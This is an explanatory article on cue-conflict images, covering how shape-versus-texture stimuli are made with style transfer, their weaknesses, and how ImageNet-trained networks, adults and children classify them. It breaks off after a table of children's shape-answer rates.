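# Cue-conflict images: comparing what neural networks and people rely on to recognise objects

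## What a cue conflict is and why researchers create one

A cue-conflict image is a picture in which two properties, such as shape and texture, suggest different objects. The best-known example is the outline of a cat filled with wrinkled elephant skin. Researchers show such pictures to people and to neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) and ask what the object is. If the answer is "cat", the person or network relied on shape; if it is "elephant", on texture. Researchers in both the psychology of vision and machine learning use the method. Since 2018 they have used it mainly to find out whether networks that classify photographs recognise objects the way people do.

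Ordinary photographs cannot settle that question, because the cues in them agree. A cue is any property of an image that helps identify the object, and the ones that matter here are shape, texture and colour. A photographed elephant has an elephant's outline, skin and colour, so an observer could name it correctly from any one of these. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) point out in *What shapes feature representations?* that shape, texture and colour often go together in real objects, especially natural ones. So even a very high score may not show which cues a network used. The review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* makes a similar point, that a high overall score does not mean a network's processing resembles the brain's.

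### The networks and what happens inside them

Most of the networks in this dispute learned from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, some so fine that a network has to tell many breeds of dog apart. Researchers report accuracy as top-1 (the network's best guess is right) or the more lenient top-5 (the right label is among its five best guesses).

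A convolutional neural network, or CNN, passes an image through a stack of layers. Early layers apply small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels, later layers combine the results over wider areas, and the last layer gives a probability for every category. AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all CNNs from the first half of the 2010s, appear often in this literature. A vision transformer, a newer design, cuts the image into patches and lets distant patches exchange information directly, so it does not have to start by combining nearby pixels and then widen the area layer by layer.

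For either design, it helps to separate the representation from the readout. The representation is the pattern of internal activity that an image produces, and the readout is the last step, which turns that pattern into an answer. Brains have representations in the same sense. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, attribute fast object recognition in primates to the representation that forms in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

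To check whether a network represents shape, Hermann and Lampinen froze the network and trained a linear classifier on the activity of one of its layers. If the classifier can identify the shape, the layer contains that information, though the network may not use it to classify the image. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, could extract more shape information from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained CNN than the network's classifications reflected. A network that labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant" may therefore still represent the cat's shape.

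### Setting two cues against each other

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made that picture with style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture statistics of another. They gave a standard ResNet-50 three images. Its top label was Indian elephant (81.4%) for a patch of elephant skin and tabby cat (71.1%) for an ordinary photograph of the cat. For the cat with elephant skin, which people still see as a cat, the top label was again Indian elephant (63.9%), followed by indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. Those three labels took up nearly all of the probability, leaving almost none for any kind of cat.

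The comparison depends on the two plain images. If ResNet-50 had failed on the ordinary cat, its "elephant" answer to the mixture would tell us nothing about how it weighs shape against texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built their conflicts only from object and texture images that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. (One picture still proves little, since style transfer can leave a particular cat hard to make out, and the experiments use many.)

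Geirhos and colleagues also tested CNNs on images without texture, using black silhouettes and line drawings of edges, and the networks' accuracy fell far below human accuracy on both. The networks may have learned little about shape, or they may have done badly because silhouettes and line drawings look nothing like the photographs they were trained on. Cue-conflict images reduce the second problem by keeping a natural-looking surface. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe the use of these images as a practical workaround and think it brought new problems.

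How researchers interpret a cue-conflict test also depends on how they define shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including inner contours that a silhouette lacks. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, so many bottles side by side make a texture, even though a single bottle has a shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead count repetitive patterns and fine surface detail as texture, and divide shape into global shape (the object's outline) and local shape (its parts). An eye or a beak is small enough to fit in a patch of "texture" but also has a contour, so the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

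### Preference, sensitivity and reliance

"The network uses texture" can mean at least three things, and much of the later argument comes from confusing them. Preference is which cue an observer follows when two cues conflict. Sensitivity is how well an observer recognises the category from one cue alone. Reliance is how much an observer's accuracy falls when researchers weaken or remove a cue.

Cue-conflict images measure preference, but networks with the same preference can differ greatly in sensitivity. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network names the shape category on 8% of the conflict images and the texture category on 2%, while another does so on 80% and 20%. Both choose shape in four out of five of the answers that match either cue, so their preference is identical, but the first network names neither category on 90% of the images. A network's preference for shape can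 also rise because it gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes.

A network's preference between cues can also differ from its reliance on them. Burgert and colleagues argue that a cue may determine a network's answer in a conflict because it is more salient in that image, even if it is no better a guide to the category. Conversely, a network may depend heavily on a cue in ordinary photographs and still go against it when the two cues disagree. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, accept this distinction and therefore say that a texture preference in conflict tests does not inherently contradict a strong reliance on shape in removal tests. But they warn that blurring an image to weaken its texture and scrambling it to weaken its shape may destroy different amounts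 of useful information, in which case the larger drop in accuracy need not show the greater reliance.

### Perceptual bias and inductive bias

An observer who regularly answers according to one cue rather than another has a perceptual bias. "Bias" here describes behaviour and does not imply an error, because neither answer is wrong in a cue-conflict image.

Inductive bias is a different idea, from the theory of learning. Gordon and Desjardins quote a definition that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980: any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". Imagine a learner whose training photographs all show elephants with both the usual outline and the usual skin. The rules "elephants have this outline" and "elephants have this skin" fit those photographs equally well. If the learner ends up with one rule rather than the other,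 something besides the examples must have tipped the balance, and that something is its inductive bias. (Psychologists ask a similar question about children, who tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape.)

A trained network's preference comes from its architecture, training data and training procedure together, so it may not reflect the network's inductive bias. In real training photographs, shape and texture are rarely as equally useful as they were for the imaginary elephants. Two breeds of dog may have similar outlines but different coats, so a network with no initial preference for texture could still learn to use it because it helps predict the labels. Changes to the training procedure, such as how photographs are cropped, can also make one cue less reliable than another. Hermann and colleagues conclude that CNNs' preference for texture seems to come from training on ImageNet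 rather than from the networks' inductive biases.

A cleaner way to look for an inductive bias is to train networks on data that favours neither cue. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial images, each showing one of several shapes in one of several textures and colours. In some training sets, shape and texture both predicted the correct label perfectly, so a network could use either or both. The researchers then tested which property a linear classifier could recover from the networks' activity.

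In both networks, shape was considerably easier to recover than texture, and when shape and colour were the redundant pair, colour was easier to recover than shape. Untrained networks had already shown the same ranking of colour, then shape, then texture. Shape's advantage over texture when the labels favoured neither cue is the reverse of the preference that Geirhos and colleagues found in the same two designs after ImageNet training. This result is only suggestive, because the experiment measured what the networks represented, not what they would answer in a conflict, and a different set of artificial textures might have been easier to learn.

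### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

Before the 2018 experiments, there were two accounts of how CNNs recognise objects, both supported by evidence. Geirhos and colleagues named them the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. According to the shape hypothesis, which was the common view, a CNN detects edges, combines them into parts such as wheels and windows, and combines the parts into a car. According to the texture hypothesis, local textures matter more to a CNN than the shape of the whole object.

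Evidence for the shape hypothesis comes from *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), which tested three CNNs on drawings of 61 common objects. Although the networks had been trained on photographs, they named about 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Removing colour lowered performance by about 15%, and reducing the drawings to silhouettes lowered it by a further 30%, but the networks still performed well above chance. People also found the silhouettes hardest, although they did better than the networks on every version of the drawings.

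The same study also tested how people and models group nine unfamiliar shapes, which differed in overall proportions and in character (spiky, smooth or made of cube-like parts). People group these shapes by character, and the deep networks' outputs mostly did too, whereas simpler image-processing models mostly grouped them by raw physical form. Kubilius and colleagues noted that a linear classifier could have learned to sort the nine shapes from a simple model's output as well, so the information was available there. In the deep networks, however, the human grouping dominated the representation without any extra training.

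These results are good evidence that CNNs are sensitive to shape, but weaker evidence that they rely on it more than on other cues, because a silhouette contains little other information. The networks also misclassified some silhouettes that every person recognised, and in one case a network classified a lion as a whistle.

The most striking evidence for the texture hypothesis came from a network that could not see whole objects at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a family of networks named BagNets by modifying ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which stops information from spreading sideways, so that even the topmost filters cover only a small square of the image. The network then works in three steps:

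- It computes a set of features for each small patch.
- A linear classifier turns each patch's features into a score for every category.
- The network averages the scores over all patches, and the category with the highest average is its answer.

Because an average ignores order, the network's output does not depend on where each patch was in the image. An image of five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

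With patches of 33×33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224×224 image, the network reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With patches of 17×17 pixels it reached 80.5%, which matches AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore get most of what it needs for a good ImageNet score from small patches, without using information about how the patches fit together.

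It is less clear that the useful information in these patches is texture. Brendel and Bethge found that the patches that counted most for each category often showed recognisable parts. BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks, and often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The BagNet result is strong evidence that local information is enough for ImageNet, but much weaker evidence about surface texture in particular.

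Even if small patches are enough to classify an image, ordinary CNNs may not rely on them alone, so Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary CNNs too. They scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local statistics but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. They also masked several separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the separate effects nearly added up to the combined effect, as they would in a BagNet. This was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that those networks use larger spatial relationships. The comparison with a bag of patches therefore fits VGG-16 well and ResNet-50 only in part.

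Kubilius and colleagues had shown that CNNs can name objects when little but shape is left, and Brendel and Bethge had shown that a network can do well on ImageNet with no access to overall shape. Both findings can be true of the same network, and neither establishes which cue determines the answer when an image contains both shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues made their conflict images to find out. Their four CNNs mostly gave the texture's category, while people overwhelmingly gave the shape's.

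## Making images whose shape and texture disagree

Networks do badly on silhouettes and edge drawings, but this may be because such pictures look unfamiliar to them, a problem known as domain shift. Consistent with this, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks fell further behind people on edge drawings than on silhouettes, even though edge drawings show more of an object's shape, including contours inside the outline. The loss of colour was not the cause, since the networks recognised greyscale photographs as accurately as colour ones. To reduce domain shift, the researchers used style transfer to make conflict images that still looked something like photographs.

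### Style transfer step by step

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, introduced the method as a way to redraw photographs in the style of famous paintings. It takes the layout from a content image and the texture from a style image. For the cat with elephant skin, the content image is a photograph of a cat and the style image is a close-up of elephant skin.

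The method also needs a CNN that can already recognise objects. Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. The algorithm keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels of a third image, which starts as random noise, until the network responds to it in some ways as it does to the cat and in others as it does to the skin.

Each filter in a CNN produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of the filter's response at every position in the image. Write $F^l_{ij}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ in layer $l$ when the input is the new image, and $P^l_{ij}$ for the same response when the input is the content image. The content loss is half the sum of the squared differences:

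$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F^l_{ij} - P^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

This loss is small only if the same filters respond at the same places in both images. Gatys and colleagues computed it at a fairly late layer (conv4_2), where the responses depend much more on objects and their arrangement than on exact pixel values. The new image can therefore have the cat's layout without its fur.

For style, the position of each response should not matter, so the method uses a statistic that leaves position out. The Gram matrix of a layer has one entry for every pair of filters. To compute an entry, multiply the two filters' responses at each position and add up the products:

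$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one that responds to dark creases and one that responds to grey, and that each feature map has four positions:

$$\text{creases: }\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{grey: }\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Read row by row, the maps are the lists (2, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1). The entries of the Gram matrix are then:

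- creases with creases: 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 5
- grey with grey: 3×3 + 0×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 10
- creases with grey: 2×3 + 0×0 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 6

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 6 & 10\end{pmatrix}$$

The 5 and the 10 measure how strongly each filter responds over the whole image, and the 6 measures how much the two respond in the same places. Swapping the left and right columns of both maps moves everything to the other side of the image. The content loss between the old and new maps is 15, but the Gram matrix stays the same. Swapping only the grey map's columns lowers the 6 to 1, because creases and grey are mostly no longer in the same places.

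The style loss measures how far the Gram matrices of the new image are from those of the style image, which are written $A^l$. For a layer with $N_l$ filters and $M_l$ positions, the loss is

$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij} - A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

and the total style loss is a weighted sum over several layers, $L_{style} = \sum_l w_l E_l$. In the example, moving both maps gives a style loss of zero, and moving only the grey map gives 50/256, or about 0.2. Gatys and colleagues used five layers, from the first to near the last, with a weight of one fifth each.

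The last step is to combine the two losses and minimise the result:

$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$$

The algorithm works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the total, adjusts all the pixels to reduce it, and repeats. This is the same calculation that ordinarily trains a network, except that it changes the image instead of the weights. *Quantitative Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2018) gives the search procedure as L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, the size Geirhos and colleagues used, has 150,528 values to adjust, and every image needs its own search. (To stylise the whole of ImageNet for training, they switched to a faster technique.)

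Usually no image satisfies both halves of the loss perfectly, so the result is a compromise, and the ratio of α to β determines which side it favours. The ratio is hard to interpret because the two losses are on different scales. The content loss is a plain sum over every response in a layer, whereas the style loss includes division by a very large number. The ratios of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 that Gatys and colleagues used for their paintings therefore do not mean that style overwhelms content. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) presents a tidier version, which averages the content loss over all responses and the Gram matrices over all positions. Even then, the ratio does not measure how easily a person or a network will recognise the cat or the elephant.

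Each position in a feature map corresponds to a patch of the image, and the patches are larger in deeper layers. The Gram matrix discards the arrangement of the patches, but it can preserve structure within a patch, because a filter may respond to a particular arrangement of lines there. Gatys and colleagues found that including deeper layers in the style loss made the local structures carried over from the style image larger and more complex.

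### The 2019 image set

Geirhos and colleagues built their set from 16 everyday categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For the shapes, they collected ten photographs per category, 160 in all, each showing a single object on a white background, because style transfer gives better results with a neutral background. For the textures, they collected three images per category, 48 in all. Most of the pictures came from web searches such as "bottle white background" or "bottle texture", and some from ImageNet's validation images, which are not used for training.

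The researchers replaced any source picture that one or more of the four CNNs (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) failed to recognise. People also recognised almost all of the final pictures.

This rule guarantees that the networks could recognise each texture by itself, but it doesn't guarantee the same for each shape. A network that recognises a patch of elephant skin can name the category from that texture, whereas one that recognises a photograph of a cat may have used the cat's shape, fur or colour. The networks scored poorly on silhouettes of the same objects, which suggests that many of the outlines were not enough by themselves.

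The 160 objects and 48 textures can be combined in 7,680 ways, too many to show one person. Geirhos and colleagues instead made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, choosing the source pictures at random. That gives 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 images, few enough for a single session. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, as when a bicycle gets a bicycle texture. These images contain no conflict, so the researchers excluded them and analysed the other 1,200. TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, distributes all 1,280, so anyone who uses that copy has to filter out the 80.

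The 1,200 images are less varied than one might expect from their number, because they reuse the same source pictures. Each object photograph appears in eight of the 1,280 images on average, and each texture photograph in about 27. If one of the three elephant textures is unusually easy to recognise, it affects dozens of images. Reuse was also uneven, as both Kim and colleagues and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, point out. Adding more source pictures, especially textures, would help with this, while testing on more combinations of the same sources would not help much.

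### Filled silhouettes

As a control, Geirhos and colleagues also used a simpler method than style transfer to make shape and texture disagree. They filled each object's silhouette with part of a texture photograph and left the rest of the image white. For more variety, they rotated each of the 48 textures to ten different angles, which gave them 480 textures for 160 silhouettes.

The researchers checked each silhouette by hand because software cannot determine which enclosed areas belong to the object. They note that a car wheel should be filled in with black, but the hole in a doughnut should not.

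In these images, "shape" means only the object's outline. They leave out details such as the cat's eyes and the line of its folded leg, which style transfer can preserve. "Texture" means unaltered pixels from a photograph, shown only inside that outline. People still mostly answered by shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker than on the stylised images.

The stylised images may have exaggerated the networks' preference, but the two sets differ in several ways at once, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The filled silhouettes have no background texture, which should make shape easier to use, and a sharp boundary against white, which makes the outline easy to find. They also have no inner contours, which should make shape harder to use. Geirhos and colleagues thought the results much harder to interpret than those from style transfer, because the images lack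 a clear-cut distinction between shape and texture. Kim and colleagues raise a related objection, that filled silhouettes in general leave out local shape.

The background probably matters. Tartaglini and colleagues gradually faded the background of the original stylised images to white, leaving only the stylised object, and every network they tested classified by shape more often. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two original sets because the object keeps its inner contours.

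### Navon letters

A much older kind of conflict image comes from psychology: Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, used large letters made of many small ones. The small letters could match the large one or conflict with it, as in a big H made of small S's. In his first two experiments, people looked at one of these figures while responding to a spoken letter name. The large letter interfered with their responses but the small ones did not. Navon took this as evidence that people process the overall structure of a scene before its details.

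Hermann and colleagues adapted these figures for networks. They treated the large letter as the shape and the small letter as the texture, and they drew every combination of two different letters at five positions in the image. This gave 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 figures, and they also rotated each one by up to 45 degrees in either direction.

Navon letters are useful because their shape and texture are built from the same 26 forms and differ only in size. The best possible score is known and is the same for both. With a stylised cat, nobody knows how well a perfect observer could recover the shape or the texture, so a difference between the two scores may come from the image. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one, and both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. AlexNet also learned the large letter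 with less data and less training time.

But the small letters in a Navon figure are a texture only in a loose sense. A row of S's repeats, as a texture does, but an observer has to recognise the shape of an S to name it. A Navon figure therefore tests something close to the difference between global and local shape, and reveals little about how observers use textures such as fur or skin. Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that the figures also look nothing like photographs, so domain shift is again a problem for any network trained on ImageNet. They avoided this problem by training networks on the letters themselves, so their result shows what a network can learn, but a network trained on photographs may still prefer something else.

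Whether people favour the large letter or the small ones can also depend on the figure's size and where they look. Kimchi (2015) says the large letter is unlikely to have an advantage when the whole figure takes up more than about 7 to 10 degrees of the visual field. According to *The forest revisited* (1981), the effect also depends on where the image falls on the retina.

### What can go wrong in a stylised image

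Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their conflict images seemed hard to recognise, for both people and networks. They had paired objects and textures at random and did not check the stylised images as they had checked the source images, so a picture that was clear before stylisation could be muddled afterwards.

There is some evidence that making these images degraded the textures more than the shapes. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed data from people whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to answer by texture. These people named the right category only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% by guessing. They may have seen the textures clearly but struggled to ignore the shapes. However, later recognition tests by Kim and colleagues also found that people were worse at naming the texture than the shape.

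The procedure does not keep the two cues equally strong. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture and a bear with clock texture in which the keyboard and the bear can no longer be recognised. An observer who answers "elephant" to the first picture reveals very little about preference, because only the texture is recognisable. In other images the shape dominates. The ratio of α to β in style transfer adjusts the balance, but the same ratio can leave a cat clear in one image and a keyboard unrecognisable in another. Balancing the cues would require adjusting the ratio for each pair and checking each result with observers. The choice of observers also matters, because a picture that is balanced for people may not be balanced for a network.

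Texture also covers more of the image than shape does. The original photographs had white backgrounds, but in the stylised images the texture fills the background too, so elephant skin appears both on the cat and all around it. This happens because each Gram matrix sums over every position in the image. The texture typically fills its whole source photograph, so an image with a large blank area would match it poorly. Burgert and colleagues, who illustrate the problem with an airplane in clock texture, argue that this biases the test towards texture. CNNs combine evidence from all over the image, so a texture that covers everything gives a stronger signal than an object that covers part of it. The fading experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues supports this argument.

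A third problem is that the "texture" also carries the colour of the style image and pieces of its shapes. An observer who answers "elephant" may have gone by the grey. Burgert and colleagues show a boat with the texture of a chair, in which contours and parts of the chairs' silhouettes are still visible. One would expect this from Gram matrices, which discard the arrangement of patches but not what is inside each patch, as the section on style transfer explained. Geirhos and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gatys's group that a linear classifier can recognise objects from a CNN's Gram matrices almost as well as the full network can. They read this as evidence that texture is enough to identify objects. It could equally mean that Gram matrices contain recognisable parts of objects, in which case a "texture" answer is partly based on local shape.

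The same thing happens on the other side. Small details of the content image often survive stylisation, and an observer can use them to give the "shape" answer without taking in the whole object. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, looked at which pixels mattered most to a network trained on stylised images. For a picture of an owl, the network was most sensitive to the area around the eye. It had learned to ignore the changed surface, yet it still seemed to depend on a local feature. (Maps of this kind show where a network is sensitive, which is not quite the same as showing what it needs.)

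Kim and colleagues looked for both kinds of leakage across the whole set by comparing how well networks recognised each category's shape in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Accuracy on the conflict images correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, which suggests that the "shape" in a stylised image is mostly local contour. Accuracy on the textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the pure shape images, which it should not do if the cues were cleanly separate. These correlations are fairly weak evidence because there are only 16 categories, and some categories may be easier than others in any form.

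Hermann and colleagues trained a BagNet, which uses only patches of 17×17 pixels and ignores their arrangement, to classify the stylised images. It learned the texture labels better than the shape labels. They take this to mean that identifying the shape in these images requires information from larger areas. The shape cue therefore probably cannot be reduced to very small details. However, a 17-pixel patch may be too small to contain a whole eye or ear, so the result does not show that an observer needs the entire outline.

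The choice of categories also makes it harder to find usable textures. Animals have fur, feathers or skin that a photographer can crop to a rectangle, but 11 of the 16 categories are man-made, and many of these have no distinctive surface. Kim and colleagues point to boats and cars, which are hard to recognise from their plain metal. They explain that the categories come from earlier research on how well networks perform on degraded images, for which large, rigid objects with clear outlines were a sensible choice.

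Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this by using crowds of objects, such as rows of bottles, which count as textures under their definition. But each bottle still has the shape of a bottle, so a network that answers "bottle" to a bear covered in bottles may have recognised the small bottles by their shape. The scoring counts that answer as a preference for texture. The elephant skin that appears in most discussions of this experiment is a much better example of a texture than many others in the set.

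Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer relies on the features of a CNN trained on ImageNet, and the CNNs in the experiment were also trained on ImageNet. The algorithm adjusts the picture until the statistics of VGG-19's responses match those for elephant skin, even if the result doesn't look like elephant skin to a person. Similar networks may therefore recognise the texture more readily than people do. Of the four networks tested, VGG-16 is the most similar to VGG-19 and had the strongest texture preference, but ResNet-50, which has a different design, had one nearly as strong. The CNNs also showed a weaker texture preference on the filled silhouettes, which are made without a network, so the use of VGG-19 cannot fully explain the preference.

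## Testing people, children and monkeys

To find out whether networks and people rely on different cues, Geirhos and colleagues also needed people to classify the same images. They tried to give people much the same task as a network, which processes a small image once and assigns it to one of a fixed list of categories.

### One trial

Each participant sat in a dark cabin, 107 cm from a screen, with their chin on a rest. Every trial had four steps:

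- A square appeared for 300 ms to show where to look.
- The image appeared for 200 ms. It covered 3×3 degrees of the visual field, which at that distance is a picture less than 6 cm wide.
- A patch of random noise of the same size replaced the image for 200 ms.
- A grid of 16 icons, one for each category, appeared for 1,500 ms, and the participant clicked on one of them.

Participants could change their answer within the 1,500 ms, and only the last click counted. The next trial then began whether or not they had answered, so a trial always lasted 2,200 ms and all 1,280 images took 47 minutes. (One version of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues gives 300 ms for the image, but the steps add up to 2,200 ms only if it was 200.)

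Before the experiment, participants named all 16 categories and practised on 320 ordinary photographs. After a wrong answer they heard a low beep and saw the correct icon light up. The cues in these photographs agree, so the feedback favoured neither.

For the conflict images, people received neutral instructions to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure. The instructions also read, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". People could earn a bonus for accuracy in the experiments on photographs, silhouettes and edge drawings, but not in this one.

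### Why the image disappears so quickly

The four CNNs in this experiment are feedforward networks, in which information passes only once from the first layer to the last. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, so a person can keep processing an image after the first wave of activity. The noise, known as a mask, is meant to interrupt this by giving the visual system a strong new pattern to process as soon as the image disappears.

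The short exposure also limits people to roughly a single glance. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, estimate that adults looking at a picture rest their eyes on one spot for about 290 ms. In 200 ms, a participant has little chance to look at the cat's outline and then look again at its skin.

This makes the comparison fairer, but people still don't process images as a feedforward network does. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. For many difficult images, the neural activity that identified the object emerged only 150 to 200 ms after the image appeared. A feedforward CNN explained the neural responses much less well at this stage, and the researchers concluded that recurrent processing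 (signals that travel back or circulate within an area) plays a part in recognising objects at a glance. If the timing in people is similar, some of this processing happens before the mask appears at 200 ms.

The procedure also leaves out most of what people normally do when they look at things, such as looking more than once, moving closer, and seeing objects in three dimensions and in a setting. Fur and skin are easier to examine up close, and Kimchi's point about Navon letters suggests that overall shape may lose some of its advantage when an object fills more of the view.

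The short exposure could favour either texture or shape. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, cite work suggesting that texture plays the main role in extremely fast recognition. If so, a brief look would favour texture. But people asked to name a texture take longer than people asked to name a shape, so a time limit might favour shape.

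### What adults answered

Of the human answers that matched either cue, 95.9% named the shape. This percentage excludes the many answers that named neither category.

Ten people took part, seven women and three men, aged 20 to 29. Later papers sometimes give the sample as 97, but that is the total for all nine experiments in the study, and nobody took part in more than one. Each of the ten saw all 1,200 conflict images, so the experiment measured these individuals quite precisely, but a group this small provides less evidence of how much people in general differ.

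The conflict slowed people down only slightly. Their median response time was 828 ms, compared with 772 ms for the group that saw the original photographs, so most of them apparently didn't spend long weighing two possible answers.

The preference also doesn't depend on style transfer, since the 32 people who saw the filled silhouettes mostly answered by shape too.

### Telling people which cue to use

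Geirhos and colleagues showed the same stylised images to two more groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape's category, and the other to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category. The first group answered almost exactly as the neutral group had, and just as fast. The second group was slower, with a median response time of 942 ms, and still chose the shape more often than the texture.

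Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore even when they try. The second conclusion is less secure. People trying to ignore shape named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, but style transfer may have left some textures unrecognisable. Someone who sees a cat covered in grey wrinkles and doesn't recognise the wrinkles may click on "cat" even if they could have ignored the shape.

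One could test whether the textures were still recognisable after stylisation by applying each one to an image with no object in it and asking people to name the texture. Without such a test, the match between the neutral group and the shape group is also ambiguous, because people who could hardly recognise the textures would give similar answers in both groups even if they had no particular preference for shape.

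Cutler and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an experiment with different images and a different response format. They covered computer models of objects from ten categories, including elephants, birds, mugs and bathtubs, each with a photographed texture from another category. They had 125 students press a key to name the shape in 160 trials and the texture in another 160.

When the images showed only a textured outline, the students identified the shape correctly 87% of the time and the texture 56% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Adding shading raised the shape score to 92% and the texture score by about two percentage points. The students also took longer to answer about texture.

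People can therefore name a texture fairly often when an object's shape conflicts with it, provided that the texture is intact. The contrast with 14.2% in the earlier experiment suggests that people did poorly there largely because style transfer had damaged the textures. That may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments also used different categories and only the earlier one gave people a fixed 1,500 ms to respond.

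Shape was still clearly easier to name. Some of this advantage may come from the order of the trials, since every student did the shape trials first and then had to stop doing what they had just practised. The choice of categories may also have contributed, as few people would recognise a bathtub by its surface. This experiment also does not replicate the 95.9% result, because students were told which cue to name, so their answers do not show which one they would have chosen.

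### Did the icons favour shape?

Burgert and colleagues raise another objection to the human data. The 16 icons were silhouette-like pictures, which showed an elephant's outline, for example, but not its skin. A participant who was unsure might therefore have picked the icon that looked most like the shape they had just seen.

This could well have happened on some trials, but it probably does not explain the result. If people had no preference, half of their matching answers would have followed texture with neutral icons. To produce a score of 95.9%, the icons would have had to turn about 46 out of every 50 of those texture answers into shape answers. The icons appeared only after the image and the mask had gone, and after 320 practice trials people already knew roughly where each category was on the screen. An influence that works mainly when people are unsure might add a few percentage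 points, but is unlikely to create such a strong preference.

The direct test would be to show the same conflict images with the same neutral instruction but replace the icons with words. Burgert and colleagues used an alphabetical grid of written names in an experiment with 20 people, but their images contained no conflict. The students in Cutler's experiment pressed keys instead of choosing pictures and still did better with shape, but they had been told which cue to use. Kim and colleagues also used text labels in the human experiment for their redesigned test.

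A list of names could also favour shape if people learn the names of objects largely from their shapes.

### Children from the age of four

If people came to prefer shape only after many years of looking at things, young children should follow texture more often than adults. Huber and colleagues tested this with 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, and with three adults. They used 240 of the stylised conflict images and mixed in 160 ordinary photographs to keep the task intuitive.

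The researchers also made the procedure easier. The image and the mask each stayed on the screen for 300 ms instead of 200. The children had no deadline for answering, and they pointed to an icon on a laminated sheet while an experimenter recorded the answer with a mouse. Each child played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide and could stop after any block of 20 images. To explain why the pictures looked strange, the experimenters said that someone had left them in the sun and some had stuck together.

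The last column of the table gives shape answers as a percentage of all answers that matched either cue.

| Age | Participants | Average number of trials | Shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 21 | 62 | 87.6% |
| 7–9 | 11 | 184 | 90.9% |
| 10–12 | 12 | 173 | 93.5% |
| 13–15 | 8 | 283 | 93.2% |
| Adults | 3 | 400 | 96.7% |

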